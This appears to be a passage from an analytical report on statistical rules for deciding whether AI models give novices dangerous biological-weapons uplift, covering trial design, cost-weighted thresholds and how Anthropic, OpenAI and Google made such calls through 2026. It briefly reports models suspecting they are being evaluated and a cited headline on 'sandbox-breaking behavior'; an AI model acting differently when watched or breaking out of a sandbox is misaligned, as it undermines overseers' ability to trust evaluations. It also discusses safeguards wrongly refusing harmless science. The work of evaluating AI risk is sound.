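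FDA (2020) announced draft guidance that would replace this policy and no longer recommends that every new diabetes drug rule out a specific degree of risk. Some of the large trials had found that the drugs reduced heart risk, and the FDA reports that its advisers preferred to base post-approval requirements on signs of danger seen during development rather than take a "one-size-fits-all approach".

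AI developers could make the same argument after a series of reassuring trials, but it would be weaker because they are trying to make each model more capable, whereas a new diabetes drug isn't systematically more dangerous to the heart than the last one. Several passes in a row are therefore less reliable evidence that the next model will pass.

One warning in the European draft that applies directly to uplift trials concerns "assay sensitivity", a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. A trial that lacks it makes the two groups look more alike than they are. This increases the risk of a false success in a trial that tries to rule out a difference, but not in one that looks for a benefit. A large uplift trial could therefore pass a dangerous model because the model refused half the questions, or because participants never learned to use it. In the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong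 and colleagues found that participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

Drug companies can directly check whether a trial can detect a real effect by adding a placebo group to a comparison of two drugs. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, something is wrong with the trial. Organisers of an uplift trial could add a small group of novices who get help that ought to work, such as an experienced tutor. If the tutored novices did no better than the control group, the trial would probably have missed the effect of a helpful model too.

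The European Medicines Agency also warns against picking an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of practical size can't rule out a difference that matters. The company should instead acknowledge that it couldn't demonstrate what it set out to. Likewise, a developer that would tolerate a gain of 3 points, but can afford only enough participants to rule out a gain of 15, should report that its trial was too small.

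### Two lines and a grey zone

Setting two cutoffs lets a decision-maker treat results between them as inconclusive. Anthropic used this rule in 2025 for automated tests in which models worked through long virology tasks by themselves. The company treated a score below 50% as ruling out the novice threshold, a score above 80% as evidence that the model had reached it, and a score in between as a reason for more evaluation.

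| Model | First virology task | Second virology task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 83%, above the upper line | 72%, between the lines |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55%, between the lines | 63.5%, between the lines |

These scores count the best of five attempts. Anthropic said the results for Opus 4 increased its concern, and that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true of every model in the grey zone, and Anthropic could equally have written that Sonnet 4 was no longer below the rule-out threshold. Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous, but the two thresholds alone didn't determine what should happen to a model between them.

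If the developer adds safeguards to every model in the grey zone, the lower line becomes the real threshold, and the upper line only determines how the developer describes the result. If the grey zone leads only to more testing, people may use the model for months without the safeguards. The FDA avoided this ambiguity with its two lines for diabetes drugs because a drug between them could be sold but normally needed a further trial.

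The grey zone also has to be wide enough to allow for noise in the test. In Anthropic's planning trials, the zone ran from 2.8× to 5×. On one plausible reading of the published margins of error, the 95% interval for Opus 4 ran from 1.4× to 4.4×, which is wider in relative terms than the zone. With that much noise, a model's measured uplift could fall on either side of the zone by chance.

One remedy is to compare the ends of the interval with the two lines. The model is below the threshold if the upper end is under the lower line, and above it if the lower end is over the upper line. Every other result falls in the grey zone. This rule clears the same models as a rule-out test at the lower line, but a small trial leads to a verdict of "unknown" instead of "crossed", which describes the trial's findings more accurately.

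### Weighing the costs of the two errors

The cost rule starts from the probability, p, that the true uplift exceeds the tolerated uplift. If the developer adds safeguards, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice if:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The probability of a crossing that should trigger action depends only on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should act when a crossing is more likely than not. If a false negative is 20 times as bad, the trigger is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. If it is 100 times as bad, the trigger is about 1%.

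The other rules also imply a ratio, though nobody has to state it. If an analyst starts with no strong opinion, the best-estimate rule treats the two errors as roughly equally bad. A rule-out test with a 95% interval clears a model only if the probability of a crossing is below about 2.5%, which makes sense if a false negative is 39 times as bad as a false positive. The significance rule requires about 95% confidence that the model helps at all, so in effect it sets the tolerated uplift at zero and treats a false positive as 19 times as bad as a false negative. Few people worried about biological weapons would deliberately choose either that threshold or that weighting of errors.

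The harm from a mistake depends on what the developer can do afterward. In a post for METR, Righetti argues that a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten a model's safeguards later. This doesn't apply to a model that people can download and keep. If a false negative lasted ten years instead of six months, and its harm grew in proportion, a ratio of 20 would become 400 and the trigger would fall from 4.8% to 0.25%.

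Righetti also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Developers could then test and refine them so that they wrongly refuse fewer scientific questions. If this halved the harm from a false positive, the trigger would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%, and weaker evidence would be enough to justify using the safeguards.

This formula treats all crossings as equally bad. If the tolerated uplift is 2×, it assigns no loss to a true uplift of 1.9× and the same loss to 2.1× as to 10×. A fuller calculation would weight each possible uplift by the harm it would cause. For the three core tasks of the 2025 trial, the pooled estimate was 1.32×, a gain of about 2 percentage points on the control group's 6.6%. If that gain carried over fully to real attempts, the added harm under Righetti's central values would be about 1,900 expected deaths a year, even though the uplift was probably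 well below 2×.

### Five verdicts on the 2025 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an improvement, not to rule one out, so the tolerated uplift has to come from outside it. The table below uses two ratios, a doubling and 2.8×, which is Anthropic's lower line for its planning trials. It also uses two differences, 3 points and 15 points. The 3 points are the approximate limit from Righetti's central values. The 15 points come from his post for METR, where he gives them as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find, not as a proposed threshold.

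Under the two-line rule, the lower line is the tolerated uplift, and the verdict depends on where the ends of the interval fall. The cost rule treats a false negative as 20 times as bad as a false positive.

| Rule | Result used | 2× | 2.8× | 3 points | 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | p = 0.759 | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Best estimate | 0.79×, or −1.4 points | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
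| Rule-out test | Upper end 2.62×, or 6.9 points | Crossed | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Two lines | Same interval | Grey zone | Not crossed | Grey zone | Not crossed |
| Cost | Probability of exceeding the tolerated uplift | Crossed (13%) | Not crossed (1.5%) | Crossed (14%) | Not crossed (under 0.1%) |

"Crossed" in the rows for the rule-out test and the cost rule means that the developer should act as if the model had crossed the line, whether or not the trial found a doubling.

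The probabilities are approximate calculations from the published results, not figures from Hong and colleagues. Those for 2× and 2.8× are based on the pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task, 1.42× with a 95% credible interval of 0.74× to 2.62×, and assume that the logarithm of the uplift is normally distributed, with 2.5% of the probability beyond each end of that interval. The same distribution gives an 85% probability that the models help at all, close to the published 85.5%, so it seems to fit well. The probabilities for 3 and 15 points are based on the raw counts of people who completed all three core tasks, with every success rate assumed equally likely before the data are counted.

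Using a different part of the evidence doesn't change the decision under the cost rule for either ratio. The pooled estimate for the core tasks gives a probability of about 7% that uplift exceeds 2× and 0.6% that it exceeds 2.8×. The raw counts give about 7% and 2%. If a false negative is at least 20 times as bad as a false positive, the developer should therefore act when the tolerated uplift is 2×, but not when it is 2.8×.

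The pass at 2.8× was narrow. Hong and colleagues calculated the upper end of 2.62× with a method suited to small counts. A simpler textbook method gives 2.83×, which would have failed. One more completion in the group with models would have raised the upper end to about 3.1× even with the better method. The trial also passed partly by luck, because the group with models happened to do slightly worse than the control group. In a trial of this size, a model that made no difference would have passed at 2.8× only about 40% of the time, and at 2× about a quarter of the time.

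The upper end is about 6 percentage points with the simpler method and 6.9 as published. Both are well below 15 points but at least twice the 3 points that the stricter decision-maker would tolerate. Doubling the control group's success rate would be a gain of 6.6 points, so a decision-maker who tolerated exactly that gain would have passed the models using the simpler method and failed them using the published figure.

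The rules can give opposite answers on the same task, as the cell culture results show. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the relative uplift was 1.28, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.63. The models crossed the threshold under the significance rule because the interval excluded 1, but they would have passed a rule-out test set at a doubling because it also excluded 2. The absolute uplift was 17 percentage points, with an interval of 1.5 to 32 points, so the models would have failed a rule-out test set at 15 points. Their effect was moderate in relative terms, and whether it was too large depends on how much uplift is tolerated and whether that limit is relative or absolute.

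### Starting assumptions

The probability in the cost rule depends partly on the analyst's starting belief, or prior. Hong and colleagues used weak priors, which rule out absurd values but otherwise have little influence on the result. Someone with firmer beliefs would reach a different probability from the same data.

A sceptic might have expected no effect, with a 95% probability that the uplift was between 0.5× and 2×. Someone more worried might have started from the median forecast made before the results were known, which was that 27% of participants would succeed with models and 12% without. That is an uplift of 2.25×, with a reasonable range of perhaps 1× to 5×. The table shows roughly what each should believe after taking into account the pooled result for a typical task.

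| Belief before the trial | Probability that uplift exceeds 2× | Probability that uplift exceeds 2.8× |
|---|---|---|
| No strong opinion | 13% | 1.5% |
| Sceptical | 1.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Worried | 24% | 2% |

With a trigger of 4.8% and a tolerated uplift of 2×, the sceptic wouldn't act, but the other two would. If the tolerated uplift were 2.8×, none of them would act. A larger trial would reduce the disagreement, because the data would count for more. With little data, the choice of prior can determine the decision, which is a serious weakness if the developer chooses the prior.

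Fixing the prior before the trial only partly solves the problem. Righetti found registered predictions a useful reference point for the 2025 trial, and a developer could take its prior from such forecasts instead of inventing one. But forecasters overestimated novices' success in that trial, so their next forecasts could be wrong in either direction. It is safer to also publish the verdict under a prior that favours low uplift and one that favours high uplift. If the verdicts agree, nobody has to settle which prior was right.

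Leaving out the prior doesn't remove the problem, because anyone who applies the rule-out test to a new model either ignores all earlier trials, written tests and expert opinion or brings them in informally after seeing the interval.

### Fixing the rule before the results

A rule constrains a developer only if the developer must choose it before seeing the data. In the 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues switched to Fisher's exact test after registering the endpoint but before registering the full analysis plan, because so few people were succeeding that the original test had become unreliable.

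The change didn't affect whether the primary endpoint was significant, since the original test would have given a p-value of about 0.64 instead of 0.76. It did matter for cell culture, where the published p-value is 0.059 but the usual form of the original test gives about 0.04, which is significant. Hong and colleagues were still blinded when they made the change, so they couldn't have made it to get a particular result. If a developer had made it after seeing the results, outsiders couldn't have told whether the aim was to correct the analysis or to get a preferred result.

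For this reason the European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after a trial. In its draft, the agency also tells companies to choose the interval method in advance, and the 2.62× and 2.83× from the 2025 trial show why. A developer should record the tolerated uplift, the endpoint, the interval method and, for the cost rule, the prior and the ratio of costs.

The decision rule should also specify how to count people who drop out. The 2025 trial counted the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Under the European draft, a trial should normally analyse everyone who was randomised, which keeps the groups comparable. But counting dropouts as failures lowers both success rates and shrinks the difference between them, which makes a rule-out test in percentage points easier to pass. Leaving them out raises the upper end of the interval for the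 difference from 6.9 to 8.2 points, while the upper end for the ratio barely moves, from 2.62× to 2.64×. With a limit of 7 points, the trial would therefore pass if dropouts were counted as failures and fail if they were left out.

A rule fixed in advance may turn out to be wrong. The organisers might discover that a step they considered critical is easy to repair, or that the model had a technical fault for half the trial. They shouldn't have to follow the rule in such cases, but they could publish the verdicts under both the original and revised rules and explain the change. Medical regulators have similar room for judgement. Under the European draft, they also consider the quality of the trial and the rest of the evidence, so meeting the margin doesn't guarantee approval.

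### Testing one model after another

Developers release several models a year, and the chance of at least one error grows with each test. If ten models each had a true uplift exactly at the tolerated limit, each would have a 2.5% chance of passing a rule-out test by luck, and the chance that at least one would pass is 22%. Under the significance rule, ten models with no effect would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false crossing.

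The same problem can arise within a single model's development. If a developer tests five equally capable versions in separate trials and releases the one that passes, it has a 12% chance of clearing a model at the limit. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training and gave its decision-makers every version's scores. Sharing all the scores is a sensible defence against a false negative, but taking the highest of several noisy scores will sometimes make a model look more capable than it is.

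Checking a trial's results repeatedly also raises the error rate. Suppose the organisers of a continuous trial, of the kind Righetti suggests, checked the results after each fifth of the participants and stopped as soon as the model passed. The chance of wrongly clearing a model at the limit would rise from 2.5% to about 7%. The organisers can prevent this by using a stricter test at each check, but only if they plan the checks in advance.

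Trial results also become less useful as models improve. A rule-out test treats every new model as unproven until it has its own trial, which is cautious but impractical if a trial takes eight weeks and a new model appears every two weeks. Under the cost rule, an analyst can use old evidence and adjust it for progress. For example, the analyst might guess that the next generation of models gives about 1.8× uplift, with a 95% range of 0.75× to 4.4×. The probability would then be about 41% that uplift exceeds 2× and about 16% that it exceeds 2.8×. Both are far above 4.8%, so the developer should add safeguards immediately and remove them only if a new trial finds lower uplift.

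That example depends entirely on the guess of 1.8×. Written tests could inform the guess, but their results would need to be discounted, and nobody has reliably measured by how much. The trials Righetti proposes running about twice a year would give the analyst results to check the guess against.

### What each rule rewards

Someone who wants a particular verdict will adapt their testing to the rule, so a good rule should make honest, thorough testing the easiest way to get a favourable result.

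Unlike the significance rule, which rewards small trials, the rule-out test discourages them. A small trial produces a wide interval, so the verdict will usually be "not ruled out". The test's main attraction is that a developer that believes its model is harmless has to recruit enough people to show it. But the test also favours rich companies, since a small developer that can't pay for a trial may have to add safeguards to a harmless model. Developers could share the cost of trials, as Righetti proposes, to reduce this disadvantage.

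The rule-out test also has less obvious faults. A developer that has already decided to add safeguards gains nothing from passing, so it may stop running trials, and then nobody learns how much its models help. A developer that wants to pass may be tempted to run a large but insensitive trial, with a task that almost nobody can finish or participants who have never used a chatbot. Setting the tolerated uplift high would also make the test easier to pass, with no extra effort.

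Under the best-estimate rule, a developer that thinks its model is below the threshold benefits from a large trial, while one that fears its model is slightly above benefits from a small trial, which is more likely to give an estimate below the threshold by chance. A second small trial gives it another chance. The remedy is to register every trial and combine the results.

With two lines, a developer may prefer to stay between them, where it can keep selling the model while promising more tests. A deadline would remove most of this temptation. If the developer hadn't resolved the uncertainty within, say, six months, it would have to treat the model as having crossed the upper line.

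Under the cost rule, disagreement shifts to the inputs. With a 13% probability of exceeding a tolerated uplift of 2×, a developer could avoid acting by claiming that a false negative is only six times as bad as a false positive, but would have to act if the ratio were seven. The developer's own estimate of the ratio will probably be too low, because a false positive mostly hurts the developer, through lost sales and annoyed customers, while a false negative mostly hurts the public. A regulator or an independent board would be better placed to set the ratio.

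### Intermediate warning levels

All five rules compare a result with a single threshold or a narrow zone around it. The written thresholds describe the final danger, a novice who can make a weapon, but no responsible trial can test the whole process. Arguing that a model has crossed a threshold is therefore harder than arguing that it hasn't, because it requires evidence about nearly every step, and anyone who disagrees can point to a single step that remains unproven.

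One proposal would keep the final thresholds and add warning levels below them, each tied to a bottleneck. Developers would choose metrics they can collect, such as how long novices take to finish a step or how often experts have to correct them. They might set separate levels for knowledge and practical work. Each level would trigger a protective measure chosen in advance, and a developer that reached a level would have to justify not acting. Google's "tracked" levels follow a similar idea.

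In the 2025 trial, a warning level set at a 25% reduction in time would have been reached on two tasks, although the trial found no gain in completion of the whole core sequence. The median time to succeed at cell culture was about 30% shorter with models. In pipetting, the warm-up exercise, Hong and colleagues found that people with models needed a median of about two days and five attempts, compared with about three days and eight attempts in the control group. For RNA quantification, 18% of people with models and 9% of the control group reached the halfway milestone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

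It is less clear whether those warnings would have been useful. Pipetting is a basic skill that most of the control group learned anyway, so learning it faster adds little danger. A warning based on cell culture is easier to justify, but most of the people who got through cell culture faster would still have failed at molecular cloning. Warning levels should therefore focus on the steps that stop most people, if experts can agree on which those are.

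More levels also mean more false alarms. If evaluators tested each of the trial's 22 recorded steps separately at the 5% level, and the steps were independent, a model with no effect would trigger at least one warning 68% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because success at one step is closely related to success at the next. Still, a developer that received a warning for almost every model would soon treat warnings as routine. Requiring a minimum gain on several related steps would reduce false alarms but delay some real warnings.

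Developers would have to set a number for each level. Deciding how much faster a novice must work before a developer has to act is no easier than deciding how much uplift is "significant", and developers would have to decide it for several steps instead of one. A detailed public list of the steps that most limit attackers could also show attackers where to concentrate. Developers might have to give the full list only to regulators or independent reviewers. Outsiders could then check that a warning had led to action, but not whether the level was sensible.

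## How developers have made the call since 2025

Apart from Anthropic's cutoffs of 2.8× and 5×, the leading developers have published no rule for deciding from a trial result whether a model has crossed the threshold. Their decisions since 2025 show roughly how each decides. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now add safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has reached the novice threshold or come close to it. They rarely base these decisions on trials with novices. The main exception is the earliest one, Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

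### Anthropic: a precaution that became the default

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections its policy then required at the novice threshold. Anthropic describes this as a precaution. The model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds. Anthropic reported ten kinds of evaluation, including the planning trial, testing by experts, long virology tasks and several sets of biology questions. The estimated uplift in the planning trial was 2.53×, below the company's lower line of 2.8×.

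This decision resembles a rule-out test, because an estimate below the line was not enough to clear the model. But Anthropic didn't apply such a test strictly. It cleared Claude Sonnet 4, whose interval may also have extended past 2.8×, because other evidence suggested that the model was weaker. In effect, the company considered whether all the evidence together could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

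The result mostly carried over to later models. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 too. After it renamed the novice level CB-1, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it used the same verb for Claude Opus 5 in July. That wording doesn't commit Anthropic to saying that the models have those capabilities. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. The scenario trial for Mythos 5 can't have settled the matter, since no team produced a plan without critical gaps.

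Anthropic used firmer wording in September, when it wrote that it "judge[s]" that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though with some uncertainty. Outside reviewers found that the company's tests of this model focused on the next level, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The firmer wording is therefore probably based on accumulated results from earlier models rather than a new trial with novices.

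The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic treats Opus 5 as past a weapons threshold if it treated earlier models that way, and finds this inheritance rule sensible. Anthropic also applied the novice-level protections to Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, even though it judged that the model gave only "limited" uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons. It later gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5.

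Inheritance guards well against false negatives and doesn't require a new trial for every release, but it also passes on any mistake. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, the procedure would not reveal this, and some of its successors may have carried protections they didn't need. Such protections can also block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce these false positives, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology.

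The novice threshold also no longer explains why some models have stricter protections than others. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5, which Anthropic also treats as CB-1. The stricter blocking presumably reflects concern about CB-2.

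thezvi questions the difference, since Opus 5 scored marginally higher than Mythos 5 on virology. Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and makes tasks more elaborate than they need to be. thezvi replies that a competent user would notice these faults and correct them. That objection is stronger for experts than for novices, who might not notice.

### OpenAI: a number for the exam

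In 2024, OpenAI put its o1-preview model below the High threshold, arguing that making a biological threat requires hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks by itself, as High. It did so as a precaution, not because it had found that novices gained a particular amount.

By October 2026, OpenAI was supporting the classification with test scores. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes the decision on GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology and drug development model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. One test of knowledge relevant to biological risk has an indicative threshold of 80% for High. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and refused 9.4%. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, to allow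 for ability that safety training may hide, and got 85.0%.

The treatment of refusals therefore decided whether the model passed this test's threshold. OpenAI had good reason to adjust for them. GPT-Rosalind-6 and the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, have the same weights, the numerical values that determine how a model works. But Astra scored 63.3% before adjustment and refused 29.2% of the questions. Most of the 15-point gap probably comes from differences in which questions each version refuses.

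OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, all apparently tests of the model alone. With refusals counted as correct, the model exceeded the indicative High threshold on three of the four evaluations compared with it, and OpenAI kept the classification. OpenAI therefore does use numerical thresholds, but they apply to the model's test scores. A score of 80% doesn't measure how much better novices do with the model than without it, and OpenAI cautions that the tests measure specific abilities rather than the full capacity to cause biological harm.

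### Google: approaching a critical level

Google DeepMind (2025) describes a two-part process. Early-warning evaluations look for signs that a model is approaching a critical capability level. A holistic assessment of the risks and the model's abilities follows, including an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

Google applied this process to Gemini 4 Argon, its frontier model of autumn 2026. The review *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's finding that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the first critical level for biological information risks. Google added protections in response. This trigger appears more cautious than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because a model can approach a level without reaching it, but the word "approaching" is as open to interpretation as "significant".

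Google's level also concerns something slightly different, because the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) limits the whole category to "information risks". If a model gave a novice dangerous information that the novice lacked the manual skill to use, a laboratory trial would show little uplift, but Google could still reasonably conclude that the model had reached its level. The chapter on these weapons in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on threat modelling, the critical and tracked levels, "static" evaluations and outside testing, but none devoted to a trial with novices.

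| Model | Verdict on the novice-level threshold | What carried the decision | Role of a novice trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule it out | Planning trial, expert testers and automated tests | One part of the evidence, written work only |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | Precaution | Not the stated basis |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Similar ability to models already treated that way | Not the stated basis |
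| GPT-Rosalind-6, October 2026 | Kept at High | Three of four tests of the model | None listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Could not rule out approaching the level | Early-warning tests and holistic assessment | No section devoted to one |

A developer that has already accepted the safeguards gains little from a novice trial, which probably explains much of the last column. Without such trials, the decisions depend on tests that models may recognise as tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. A beginner's muddled question about a failed experiment may look less like an evaluation than an exam question does, although no published trial has checked this.

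### Releases come faster than trials

Even a developer that wanted to run a laboratory trial would struggle to finish it before a release. In his post for METR, Righetti says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The 2025 laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, not counting preparation, and four new frontier models appeared in that time, a pace of 13 every six months.

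The schedule for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, shows how little time there is for testing before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that SecureBio, an outside assessor, got access on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. An eight-week trial that began on the day SecureBio got access would have ended about five weeks after the release.

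Within the three weeks, SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in one of the safety tests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. SecureBio also found no distinct step change in biological capability from earlier models. Automated tests like these fit within a release schedule, but they can't show whether novices would succeed.

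Companies could once avoid the problem by treating models' below-expert scores on biology tests as evidence of low risk. Righetti points out that this argument no longer works. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

### Righetti's proposal

Righetti proposes adding large randomised trials that don't follow the release schedule. Developers would keep running quick tests on every model, while a dedicated team ran a trial about every six months, perhaps more often later. Each trial would cover several models and show whether the quick tests were still a reasonable guide to what novices can do.

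Righetti argues that money is not the main obstacle. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two of the written tests that developers use. Written tests can be reused on new models, but he notes that much of their value lay in showing that models were worse than experts, and models now overtake experts within months. Companies could pool the cost of trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them. Two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8 million, or about $1.3 million each if three developers split the cost.

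But that price only covers a trial about as large as the last one, which would usually fail to detect a doubling of the success rate on the full sequence. Righetti says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. This is true if participants can use any model they like, as in 2025, but the trial then measures the combined effect of all the models. To find out which model crossed the threshold, the organisers would need a separate, sufficiently large group for each.

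Righetti's proposal also explicitly requires that release decisions be meaningfully reversible. He says it fails if a release can't be rolled back (as with a downloadable model), if the danger between trials is intolerable, or if the next trial is too far away.

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks about two months after launch, which shows that a company can change the safeguards on a closed model quickly. It could presumably have tightened them as fast. But stricter safeguards can't take back advice the model has already given, such as help writing a workable plan. Being able to tighten safeguards limits how long new people can get dangerous help, so it is most useful when an attack requires months of further advice.

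This is another reason to have safeguards ready before a trial's results come in, as Righetti recommends. Filters like those Anthropic and OpenAI use probably took teams of engineers months to build, and a developer that started building them only after a trial showed a large uplift would extend the period of exposure by those months.

### How long a null result lasts

The 2025 trial's finding of no significant uplift can support a judgement about a later model only if that model doesn't help novices much more than the models of early 2025 did.

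How long the result stays valid depends on how fast uplift grows and how close the trial's upper estimates were to the limits. The trial could rule out an uplift of 2.8×, because the upper end of its interval was 2.62×, and a gain of 15 percentage points, because the upper end of that interval was 6.9 points. The table shows how long each upper end would take to reach its limit at two invented growth rates, assuming it grows at the same rate as uplift.

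| Growth in uplift | Time until 2.8× is no longer ruled out | Time until 15 points is no longer ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | About 4 months | More than 4 years |
| Doubling every year | About 5 weeks | About 13 months |

Nobody has measured the actual growth rate. But even at the slower rate, a decision-maker using the 2.8× limit would have needed new evidence by about the end of 2025. With a limit of a doubling or 3 points, the result did not rule out uplift above the limit even when it was new.

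How long a null result holds depends partly on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a model that knows more biology might not help much, but if the model gave them wrong advice, the next one might. Rodriguez and colleagues found that wrong advice was a substantial part of the problem and that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so at least this part of the result is out of date.

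Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its written planning trials were an important update to RAND's null result with models from summer 2023. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because RAND used models with their safeguards on and scored teams rather than individuals. Still, less than two years separated RAND's null result from the large gain Anthropic measured with Opus 4.

The control group's result should last longer. Righetti says that people had disagreed sharply about how well novices do without AI, and the trial showed that 6.6% of them could complete the core tasks under its conditions. This figure will also change as AI-written material spreads across the internet, but probably more slowly than the models improve. So the 2025 trial is still useful for planning a new trial, though it is weak evidence for clearing a 2026 model. Anthropic and OpenAI have not used it to remove their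 novice-level protections.

### Whether experts benefit first

Some critics think novice trials test the wrong people. Experts know which questions to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they will probably get useful help from a model before beginners do. A developer that waits for a trial to show that novices can complete the work may therefore act months or years after people with partial training began using models to get past their own obstacles.

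The critics add that past attackers were often trained. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably responsible for the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This case supports the objection only moderately, because work that could support a weapon isn't proof of intent, and scientists' detailed questions may be easier to detect than a beginner's vague ones.

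Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5 is better evidence. Anthropic thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but found its effect on people with undergraduate-level knowledge hard to judge. Well-resourced actors may not be experts themselves, but they can hire experts.

The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out such an attack if able to. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but an average of only 0.2 among 200,000 with doctorates in biology. A model that raised the experts' chance of success by 30 percentage points would add an average of 0.06 successful attackers. Raising everyone else's chance by 0.02 percentage points would add as many.

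This calculation assumes that intent is equally common in both groups and that every attacker has the same means, which the historical cases give some reason to doubt. It still partly reconciles the two positions, because novices could account for most of the added danger even if their gain were far too small for any feasible trial to detect. Expert uplift would then be a useful early warning, even for someone worried mainly about novices.

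Measuring expert uplift can't replace measuring novice uplift, because the thresholds concern people with basic training, and a model might help experts for years without making beginners competent. Righetti also expects expert trials to be substantially harder than novice trials, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define. He recommends starting pilots now.

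Experts also differ greatly in experience, so two small groups could easily be unequal. One proposed remedy is a crossover trial, which compares each expert with themselves. Each does one task with the model and a similar task without it, and half use the model first. If scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.7, a crossover trial needs only about 15% as many people as a trial with separate groups, or 15 experts instead of 100. But the tasks have to be equally difficult, and experts who use the model first may carry what they learn into the task without it.

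### Criteria that outsiders can't check

Outside critics have mostly accepted the developers' verdicts but not the published reasons for them. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's decision on the level above the novice threshold rested largely on the written protocol trial, in which the model only just stayed below the score cutoff. One critic agreed that the model was probably below that higher level, partly because he assumed it was not a great leap from its predecessors. He said the system card alone would have left him much less sure.

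The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2, but objected that it depended on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to test for other kinds of risk, but had disclosed no outside testing for chemical and biological weapons.

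Google's 217-page report on Argon didn't satisfy thezvi either, because many of its scores came without enough context to interpret them. He accepts that the three companies' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far. He worries that holistic assessment works only when the people in charge take the purpose of the rules seriously, and that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

The developers answer these criticisms partly by admitting uncertainty and partly by publishing more. Anthropic supports publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests and says that people inside the company debate even the size of the risk. Google says it expanded its reporting because rapidly improving models require more transparency. Companies can't safely publish everything about these weapons, and Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section on the scope of its redactions.

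For the novice threshold, secrecy does less harm when a developer has already assumed that its model crosses the threshold and added safeguards. It matters more when a developer clears a model, loosens a filter or decides that one model needs less protection than another. In those cases, keeping data secret for safety doesn't require the developer to be the only judge. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suggest giving an independent assessor all the non-public data behind a decision, answering the assessor's follow-up questions, and letting the assessor publish only a conclusion.
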